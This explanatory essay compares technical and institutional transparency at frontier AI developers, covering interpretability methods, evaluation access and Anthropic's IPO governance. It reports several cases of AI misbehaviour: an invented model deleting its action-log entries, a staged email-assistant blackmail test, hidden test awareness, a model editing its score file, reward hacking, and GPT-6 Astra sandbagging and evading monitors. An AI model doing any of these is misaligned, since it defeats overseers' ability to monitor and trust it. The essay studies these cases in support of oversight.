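# Technical and institutional transparency in AI development, and the limits of periodic disclosure

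## Two things an outsider may want to know: how the model works and how the company decides

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which outsiders can find out how an AI system works and how the organisation that builds it makes decisions about it. It matters most for companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because these companies have the fullest evidence about what their models can do and what could go wrong. Some governments now require them to release part of this evidence. The European Union's AI Act and a 2024 California law, for example, require developers to publish information about their training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, judges that such rules still leave important gaps.

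In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) call transparency the most widely cited principle in AI ethics. They argue that its meaning depends on who is asking for it and why.

Calling a company "transparent" is therefore vague unless we specify who receives the information, what it is about, who supplies it, when it arrives, and how the recipient can check it. For example, a regulator might learn from the developer's own report that a model had failed a safety test, but only three months later and without access to the test records. The regulator would have been in a much better position to act if it had learned this on the day of the test, from an outside laboratory, or with the records attached.

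*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) argues that the meaning of a disclosure depends partly on its audience and the system around it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) holds that a person's role determines which questions they may legitimately ask. A job candidate, for example, may ask whether she was hired, even if she already knows. What the information is about also matters. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds a gap between the aims of disclosure rules and what they require. California's law requires developers to state whether their datasets include personal information. A developer can comply by truthfully answering "yes", which tells a resident little about whether her own posts are in the data.

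Technical transparency means that outsiders can learn how a model works: its internal computation, reasoning text, training and tested behaviour. Institutional transparency means that they can learn how the company decides: who holds authority, what interests those people have, what they decided and why. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, makes a similar-looking division in compliance work. It labels each transparency measure as technical, organisational or both, apparently according to who has to do the work. For example, it labels telling people what a system is for as organisational, although this informs them only about the system, not about how anyone reached a decision.

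Openness, interpretability and explainability also mean different things. Openness usually means publishing a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, for anyone to download. Bommasani and colleagues warn against confusing openness with transparency. Developers of open-weight models do disclose more on average, especially about how they built the model, but publishing weights doesn't commit them to disclosing anything else. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Explainability is a looser term for any account, in terms people can follow, of why a system produced a given output, whether or not that account comes from inside the model.

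Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, an article in the journal *European Law Open*, treat transparency as only the first step in accountability. A court, parliament or regulator must then take up the information, question the people responsible, hear their justification and be able to impose consequences. If nobody acts on a disclosure, they regard that as a failure of accountability, not of transparency.

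### An approval over an objection

An invented case shows the difference. A company has trained a new model and wants its own engineers to use it for writing and running code. This is called internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. The safety team tests the model on 200 tasks, and in three of them the model deletes lines from the log of its actions. The head of the team objects in writing and asks for a month to find the cause. The chief product officer overrules her the same afternoon, and the model goes into use on 3 March. He owns shares in the company, which is about to raise money at a price that depends on how fast its products improve.

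The company's decision hierarchy is the order of people and bodies who propose, review, approve and may overrule a decision. Here the engineers propose, the safety team reviews and the executive has the last word. The executive's shares give him a conflict of interest, which is a stake, such as equity, pay or future business, that could bias a person or body whose judgment others rely on. He has this conflict whether or not he thought about the shares when deciding.

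Suppose an outsider receives a complete account of the model's internals, which present interpretability methods cannot provide. She learns which computation led to the deletions, and whether the model treated the log as clutter or as something people use to monitor it. She can check whether the reasons given in the model's chain of thought, the text it writes as it reasons before it answers or acts, were the ones that drove its behaviour. She can predict where else the behaviour will appear and trace it to a stage of training. This would tell her whether the safety team had good grounds for worry, but not that anyone had worried, that somebody had asked for a month, who refused it or what he owned. She would not even know that the company had put the model to use, since the weights are the same whether the model runs on the company's servers or sits unused on a disk.

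An outsider might instead have a complete account of the decision. She can read the objection and the executive's reply, including any reasons he gave. She can see his shareholding, who else could have stopped the deployment, whether the board heard of the dispute and whether the company followed its own procedure. She still cannot tell whether the deletions were dangerous, because the memo and the reply record what two people believed about the model, and both may have been wrong. The account also would not prove that his shares influenced him, since a colleague without shares might have made the same choice. Whether a month's delay was worthwhile remains a judgment about acceptable risk, which neither this account nor a technical one can settle.

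Either kind of transparency can exist without the other, as the four combinations in this case show.

| | Outsiders can learn how the company decides | Outsiders cannot learn how the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can learn how the model works | They can judge whether the objection was sound, and they know who set it aside and what he owned. | Researchers download the weights and find the cause of the deletions. They never hear of the objection. |
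| Outsiders cannot learn how the model works | They read the objection, the reply and the share register. They must take the test results on trust. | They may not know that the model exists, since internal use requires no launch. |

The mixed cells have real examples. A developer that releases its weights but keeps its minutes private belongs in the upper right. Public bodies can come close to the lower left, since a ministry may release its file on the purchase of an algorithm but know little about the algorithm itself. Busuioc and colleagues report that the Netherlands Court of Auditors found this lack of knowledge in ministries that had outsourced development, and that the responsible minister referred questions to the supplier.

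Research on what people want from transparency has tended to focus on the model and the product. Smith and colleagues asked 400 people about thirteen features, including source citations, training data information and independent audits. None of them covered who inside a company approves a model or what that person stands to gain.

### Who writes the account

A company can inform outsiders in two ways, which Busuioc and colleagues call the logic of disclosure and the logic of communication. Under disclosure, the company hands over documents, data or source code in close to their original form, and readers draw their own conclusions. Under communication, the company keeps the material and gives outsiders its own description of it.

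They argue that explanation can protect secrecy. In their account, policymakers come to treat transparency as a duty to explain because complex models are hard to understand even for someone who can see inside them. The provider then writes the explanation, often by building a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Different techniques applied to the same model can identify different factors as decisive, so the provider can pick a convenient answer. Outsiders can't check the explanation against the original model, which stays confidential. And once an explanation exists, demands to open the original start to seem redundant, which gives the provider a better excuse for keeping it secret.

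The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that an explanation wholly faithful to a model would be the model itself, so any simpler substitute must depart from it somewhere. Other work shows that owners can rig explanation models to hide bias from auditors. Institutions outside AI also offer simplified accounts in place of the original material. Under pressure to open up, the European Central Bank described transparency in its annual reports as structuring information so that the public could understand it, while resisting giving access to the raw material.

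In the invented case, the company might publish one sentence: "Internal review identified rare logging irregularities, and after careful discussion leadership judged the risk acceptable." The company's lawyers could defend every word, but readers could not learn from it about the objection, the month's delay or the shares.

The legal part of the argument needs updating because it rests on the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. Under that draft, providers largely decided for themselves what "sufficiently transparent" meant. Supervisory authorities could obtain source code and training data but had to keep them confidential, and people harmed by a system had no way to complain to those authorities. The enacted law gives people a right to lodge a complaint, as Bommasani and colleagues note. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) reads the final Article 13, the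 main transparency duty for high-risk systems, as a mixture of explainability, traceable data and processes, and notices to users. The worry about providers writing their own explanations therefore still applies. On that reading, the article also concerns the system and its documentation, so it does not cover a meeting at which an executive overrules a safety team.

People may also be unable to understand raw disclosures. "Seeing without Knowing" (2018), an article by Ananny and Crawford to which Busuioc and colleagues respond at length, argues that looking inside a system is not enough to understand how it behaves or how it came to be that way. A neural network can have hundreds of layers and billions of weights, all of which may contribute to a single output, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. Other critics compare finding the relevant detail in a full release to finding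 a needle in a haystack. Kroll and co-authors add that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and may help tax cheats game the system that selects them for audit.

Busuioc and colleagues reply that journalists, academics and regulators can study the material on behalf of laypeople and raise the alarm. Without disclosure, these experts have to guess, as they did with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in it, and other analysts partly reconstructed it from outside, but the question of bias remained open because nobody could inspect the model itself. Busuioc and colleagues also argue that transparency was never meant to control algorithms, so critics shouldn't fault it for failing to do so.

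Disclosure and communication are harder to separate than they appear in this exchange. Flyverbom (2016), in *Transparency*, treats all transparency as managing what others can see, and a document is always somebody's version of events. The safety head wrote her memo to win an argument. Still, her memo and the executive's reply give a reader two versions to compare, instead of only the one in the company's published sentence.

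The objection about unreadable material is also much stronger for models than for decisions. Almost no one can read a file of weights, so an outsider needs both an explanation and someone skilled enough to check it against the weights. When a decision is recorded in a one-page memo and a three-line reply, outsiders can read the originals themselves. A company that publishes only a summary of such a decision may have other reasons, such as the privacy of the employee who objected, but it cannot claim that the originals are too complex to understand.

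### Four tests, and the matter of timing

Bommasani and colleagues give a more practical standard. They write that disclosure helps outsiders see a company's decisions more clearly when the information is available, shareable, legible and verifiable. They don't define these four terms, but the ordinary meanings are enough to assess much of the invented case.

Information is available if somebody has it. The written objection is available, but the executive's reasons may not be if he gave them in a corridor and nobody took a note. The cause of the log deletions is not available on 3 March, because even the company does not know it. No rule can make a developer disclose what it has never found out, which is one reason Bommasani and colleagues call for risk assessment by third parties.

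Information is shareable only if it can leave the company without doing undue harm. The exact instructions that make the model delete its log might help an attacker, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend giving such details first to those who can fix the fault. General facts about a risk can usually be public, and commercially sensitive ones can go to a government that keeps them safe. Disclosing that the objection exists endangers nobody's security, but a company may still withhold that fact, for instance through a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an outsider's report before publication.

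Only a few specialists can understand a table of activations, while most adults could follow a company memo. Companies appear to serve specialists better in general. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 53% of people who build AI products said current transparency practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 28% of ordinary users. The sample was not random, and the researchers found many of the 56 policymakers through personal contacts, so the gap between the 94 builders and the 250 users deserves more weight than the policymakers' figure.

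The last and hardest test is verifiability, which means that an outsider can check a disclosure without having to trust the discloser. An attestation is a signed statement, by a person or by hardware, that something is the case. Suppose the executive signs one to confirm that he considered every safety objection. He can be held to account if he lied, but the reader cannot tell from his signature whether he did. To find out, she would need the memo, the test records and some assurance that the company had withheld nothing else. Bommasani and colleagues make this point with tobacco manufacturers, who privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing doubt. Those statements were available, shareable and legible, even though they contradicted what the manufacturers knew.

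Timing matters as much as content. Periodic disclosure is information released on a schedule or at each product launch. Its main forms are the system card and the risk report. A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A risk report is a recurring assessment of the risks from all the developer's models, including unreleased ones. Event-driven disclosure is information released within a set time after something happens. Continuous transparency is standing access or a running record that lets an outsider follow events as they occur. One example is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its internal systems and staff. Heald (2006), in *Varieties of Transparency*, made a related distinction for public bodies between transparency in retrospect and transparency in real time. In the invented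 case there is no launch, so there is no system card. If the next risk report is due on 30 June, outsiders wait seventeen weeks for any word of the decision, and by then the company may have replaced the model. A duty to report incidents helps only if someone at the company classes three deleted log entries as an incident. An embedded evaluator could have read the objection on the afternoon it was written, if the agreed access covered written exchanges between executives and safety staff.

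## What examining a model's internals can and cannot show

Nobody inside or outside a company can yet give the kind of complete account of a model's internals imagined for the deleted log entries. But researchers can read parts of a model, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used such readings when assessing a model for release.

### From activations to an explanation

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the last layer's output. Researchers call these lists activations. Each activation is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and most methods rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in that space.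 A researcher who knew the direction for "this is a test" could measure how far a given activation extends along it.

The easiest way to look for such a direction is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts she has labelled, say 500 test prompts and 500 ordinary requests. She fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for activations h from tests and negative for the rest. She can then score any new text, but she has to know in advance what she is looking for. A high score also doesn't prove that the model uses the information, because a probe may recover something the model encodes but never uses, as Gurnee and colleagues note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic. The probe may also have learned to measure length if the test prompts happened to be longer than the ordinary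 ones.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of the model's activations. It converts each activation h into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, none below zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

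L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes every feature in use, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the network could spread each activation over hundreds of features, and none of them would mean much by itself.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let h = (4, 3) and λ = 0.1, and let the network have three directions of length one: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6). The network can rebuild h exactly from 4 units of d₁ and 3 of d₂, for a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. It can also rebuild h exactly from 5 units of d₃ alone, for a loss of 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Using 4.95 units of d₃ reduces the loss slightly further, because the squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The best solution under this loss therefore rebuilds the activation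 slightly too small.

The directions come without names. To name d₃, a researcher collects the passages where it is strongest, or asks another model to describe those passages. If they are all scenes from novels, she may label the direction "fiction", but it might respond to quotation marks instead.

An attribution graph is a diagram that links features to show how the model got from one prompt to one output. The weight of an arrow from feature A to feature B is A's strength multiplied by the slope at which B responds to A on that prompt. If A has strength 5 and the slope is 0.4, A contributes 2 to B. The researcher starts at the output and follows the largest arrows back. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, mentions that Anthropic's earlier work of this kind traced multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers only one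 prompt, and whatever the dictionary of features failed to reconstruct appears in the graph as an unexplained remainder.

To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers change the feature and watch the output. They can remove it (ablation), strengthen it (steering) or swap it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The answer would have stayed at 8 if the pattern had only accompanied the calculation.

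### Reading the words a model could say

To find the "spider" pattern, Gurnee and colleagues developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It looks for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They start with a tiny change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how much the final layer's activation changes at every position t′ from t onwards. The table of these slopes is a Jacobian matrix. They then average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

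J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, a matrix of slopes averaged across prompts, then apply the model's own last step, which converts activations into word scores and so gives a ranked list of words. They average because a slope from one prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the word's role in that prompt. They use the term J-space for the part of an activation that can be rebuilt from a few word directions, usually no more than 25.

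They tested the method on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider. Replacing the middle step with another moved the answer that matched the new step to the top in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but it carries a disproportionate share of this kind of reasoning. In another test, with 90 prompts, they found a direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, changed it in 28%, and in 6% once they stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

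Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that removing the J-space's most active contents left the model fluent but cut its multi-step reasoning to near zero. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness. The researchers claim that the J-space functions similarly to the workspace in that theory, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

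### Detecting that a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. It undermines a release assessment the way advance notice undermines a restaurant inspection, because good behaviour during the test may not continue afterwards.

In a scenario staged by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model was processing the emails, before it had written anything, the lens ranked "leverage" and "blackmail" highly, but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the directions for "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and similar words, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail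 rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

The altered model still declined to blackmail in the large majority of runs, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong, so suspicion alone did not explain its good behaviour. The rate of 13 in 180 does not estimate how often users would encounter blackmail, because nobody uses the altered model. But a company that published only the first result, zero in 180, would have led readers to put too much confidence in that figure, even though it was accurate.

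Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic used related methods to assess Claude Mythos Preview, including probes and a tool that translates activations into words. Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed in writing. Someone who read only the model's text would have missed most of this awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to it, in both Mythos Preview and the earlier Opus 4.6, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

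Gurnee and colleagues also ran the J-lens on transcripts from the audit that preceded Opus 4.6's release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. As the model typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output. A careful reader could see the edit in the transcript, but the lens added evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake, which an ordinary log can't easily provide.

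### Chain of thought as a second window

A model's chain of thought is much easier to use than its activations because it is already text. Researchers can also edit it to test whether it affects the model's behavior, as Apollo Research did with OpenAI's o3 in a joint project with OpenAI. Removing passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. In this experiment, at least, the written reasoning affected what the model did.

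A model's explanation of its reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and colleagues, cites earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had reached the sum. A chain of thought can also become less informative from one model to the next. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers describes chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

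Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect its misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

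OpenAI cautioned that most of this evidence came from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. The system card used blunter language than the overview, including the phrase "substantial decrease", which The Stack quotes in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

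The decline also weakens other measurements. On 9 September, OpenAI revised a section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. In the revision, OpenAI stresses that it counts only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. A low count is therefore weaker evidence that such reasoning is rare when the model writes less of its reasoning down.

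Outsiders often can't read a model's chain of thought. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 post from the Social Science Research Council, reported that OpenAI gave users only a summary, and that no tool existed for checking the summary against the original. The post gives two motives for withholding the raw text. Publishing it would pressure the company to clean it up during training, which might teach a model to stop writing down its bad ideas. Competitors could also use the text to train cheaper models of their own, a practice known as distillation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, however, showed users the full reasoning of its R1 model.

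### From partial readings to outside understanding

Researchers can read part of a model, but whether outsiders understand the model depends on how much of it the readings cover, how accurate they are and who is able to make them.

Even the best current methods have limited coverage, so a reading that shows no problem is weak evidence that there is none. The J-lens names only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates the three. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some later ones. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a misaligned behaviour might become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as writing Spanish did.

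Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote another of the invited commentaries, expects the J-lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He would use it to generate hypotheses during an audit, and says that basically no existing method reliably flags everything important. Methods that describe an activation in full sentences can express relations between concepts, unlike word lists, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that these methods require more computation and may describe content that the activation does not contain.

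Outsiders have been able to check the method. Nanda reproduced the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and Anthropic released code and helped set up a public demonstration on open models. This is good evidence that the J-lens works beyond Claude. However, outsiders cannot repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic keeps that model's weights private. Readers have to rely on Anthropic's own account for that result and for the Mythos Preview figures.

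Moller's *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* describes the resulting imbalance as interpretability that is "shallow for outsiders and deep for insiders". The companies that can examine the models most closely also profit from the impression that someone understands them. Moller's example is an Anthropic research page on emotion concepts in Claude, which has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller attributes the bias to emphasis and framing, not fabrication. A paper can show that a mechanism exists while also encouraging readers to trust the company that found it. Moller extends the criticism to firms such as Goodfire, which sell interpretation instead of models.

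The publications discussed here include findings unflattering to the companies that released them. Anthropic reported the 13 blackmail attempts, and OpenAI announced its monitorability problem on launch day. Still, each company chose what to examine and publish, and outsiders cannot tell which readings it left out.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wants outside evaluators to have more of what developers have. It argues that evaluators must now assume that a model's awareness of being tested affects every test in which they see only its inputs and outputs. More capable models will probably hide this awareness better, and safety training may make a bad tendency less visible without removing it. Governments and outside evaluators may then be unable to make or check strong claims about loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's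 control.

Apollo asks for several kinds of access, each suited to a different test.

| Access | What an evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Find passages in which the model writes that it may be in a test |
| Ability to edit the reasoning | Remove or insert such passages and see whether behaviour changes |
| Activations | Look for awareness that the model does not put into words |
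| Versions with weaker safeguards | Look for tendencies that safety training suppresses |
| Ability to steer the model | Suppress its awareness of the test and run the test again |

It also asks that outside evaluators be allowed to fine-tune models, or train them further. If a company's own evaluators relied on some form of access, it wants outside evaluators to get an equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already counts the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Apollo suggests that official guidelines spell out what outside evaluators should get.

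The objections concern security and trade secrets. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without any of the company's safeguards. Even without theft, a version with weaker safeguards would be dangerous if malicious users got access to it. Competitors can use raw reasoning for distillation, and detailed access to activations might also show them the workings of a model the company has spent a great deal of money developing.

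Apollo replies briefly that deeper access is compatible with protecting security and intellectual property if companies build the infrastructure for it. It suggests isolated environments for the most sensitive tests and leaves the technical details to the research community. Isolated environments are a reasonable protection against theft, because evaluators can study activations on the company's own machines without taking a copy of the weights. They protect trade secrets less well, because evaluators remember what they have seen. A company would probably want confidentiality terms, which could keep the public as uninformed as before. Evaluators would also have to trust that the activations came from the model on sale, unless a cryptographic proof connected the two.

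Apollo does evaluations for AI companies, and wider access would make that work more valuable, so its proposals deserve close examination. But the Mythos Preview figures came from Anthropic, and they support Apollo's main point that examining text alone misses a good deal.

### What a readable model leaves open

Some critics hold that being able to read a model's internals is not enough to govern it. Moller draws on the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who argue that explaining how a system reached a decision does not establish whether the decision was right or whether anyone should have used the system at all. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a researcher traces the rejection to the applicant's postcode. The applicant now knows the cause, but she still needs someone with the authority to reconsider the decision and a rule on whether postcodes are a legitimate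 reason for rejection.

Evidence from a model's internals can refute a company's claim about the model, even when it explains only part of the model. If a company said that its model behaves well whether or not it suspects a test, an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would count heavily against that claim. One well-supported counterexample can refute a general claim of safety, but the methods miss too much for even a long series of tests that find no problems to establish one. A regulator with the power to delay a release could act on the counterexample without understanding the rest of the model.

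Internals can also preserve traces of how a company trained its model. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during training, and to hide that it did so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on neutral prompts, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23, but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective. An outsider with this kind of access might discover that a company had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

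A model's weights contain no record of how the decision to release it was made, who approved it, or what those people stood to gain. An evaluator who confirmed the 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview would not know what rate would have been too high, who set that limit, or whether they set it before or after seeing the result. The internal deployment chapter of OpenAI's system card for Astra describes new alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, and monitoring that alerts people who can stop a task. It does not say who sets the pass mark or who may waive it. The safety overview says that "we" are releasing Astra, but does not name any person or committee that accepted the drop in monitorability.

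## What disclosing authority and conflicts of interest can and cannot show

Outsiders have to rely on documents to learn who approved a model's release, and no single document covers everything they need. They have to find out who owns the company and controls its votes, who appoints the board, who approves training and release, and who can overrule those decisions. They also need to know what executives and staff stand to gain, and what business the company does with its investors, suppliers and customers.

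Companies disclose much about authority and conflicts of interest to investors. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must publish a prospectus as part of Form S-1, a registration statement filed with the stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) filed its Form S-1 publicly on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

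OpenAI has not published its S-1. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company submitted it confidentially in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) that he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the SEC lets a company keep a draft S-1 private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Outsiders may therefore have to wait until shortly before the sale to read OpenAI's.

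| What an outsider wants to know | Where the answer would be | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company and controls its votes | Prospectus, company charter | Public since October 2026 | Public in outline, from its 2025 restructuring |
| Who appoints the board | Prospectus, company charter | Public | Public |
| Who approves training and release | Safety framework, approval records | Framework public, records mostly private | Framework public, records mostly private |
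| Who may overrule whom | Framework, charter, board minutes | Formal powers public, minutes private | Formal powers public, minutes private |
| What executives and staff stand to gain | Prospectus, later shareholder filings | Public for directors and top executives | Mostly private |
| Dealings with investors, suppliers and customers | Prospectus and attached contracts | Main terms public | Partly visible in its partners' filings |

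### What Anthropic's prospectus added

Before October, outsiders had to piece together much of Anthropic's financing from other companies' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found $8.0 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) in Amazon's quarterly report and another $134 million of exposure in an investment fund's accounts. Fortune promised in the headline of *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) that the share sale would finally reveal how much the two companies had at stake.

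Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of power. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly own Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds another special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Neither special share gives its holder any claim on profits. Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

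Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, people with large stakes in the company can overrule the trustees, even though Anthropic wants the trustees to have no stake in it. He expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

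Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, exempts the company from some rules on independent committees because the Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell.

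The prospectus also let readers quantify individual conflicts of interest. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering and keep roughly 240 million. At the offer price of $83, each founder's sale was worth about $280 million and the remaining stake about $20 billion, counting stock options at the full share price. One of the seven founders, Christopher Olah, leads Anthropic's interpretability research, so readers of that research can now look up his stake in the company.

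The founders' pay is small compared with these holdings. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million in 2025, mostly in shares and options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. A 1% change in the share price moves the value of his holding by about $200 million, eleven times his 2025 pay. An outsider who knew only his pay would badly underestimate what he could gain or lose from a delayed release.

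Some directors without founder stakes also planned to invest. Financial Express reported a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell, who sits on the safety and risk committee. A charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Liddell's purchase would be smaller but would create a more direct conflict, because he would keep the profit, while money in a charitable fund has to go to charity.

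### Investors who are also suppliers

Anthropic's relations with the large cloud companies are harder to classify. In its prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, it calls them "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

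Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic. It may own at most 12% of the company, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. But Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a target for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts attached to the prospectus, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A safety delay that reduced revenue might therefore also put funding at risk, even if no investor had voted against the delay.

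Even a public filing can be hard to read. NDTV Profit reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion and could invest another $20 billion, while Hindustan Times, describing the same filing, put the figures at about $18 billion and $15 billion. Both pairs add up to $33 billion, so the outlets probably disagree about how much Amazon had already paid.

### What securities law requires and AI laws leave out

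Anthropic covers these subjects because American securities rules require it to. A prospectus must list the shareholdings of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The company must also report what it pays its highest-paid executives, describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, executive or large shareholder has a material interest, and attach its most important contracts.

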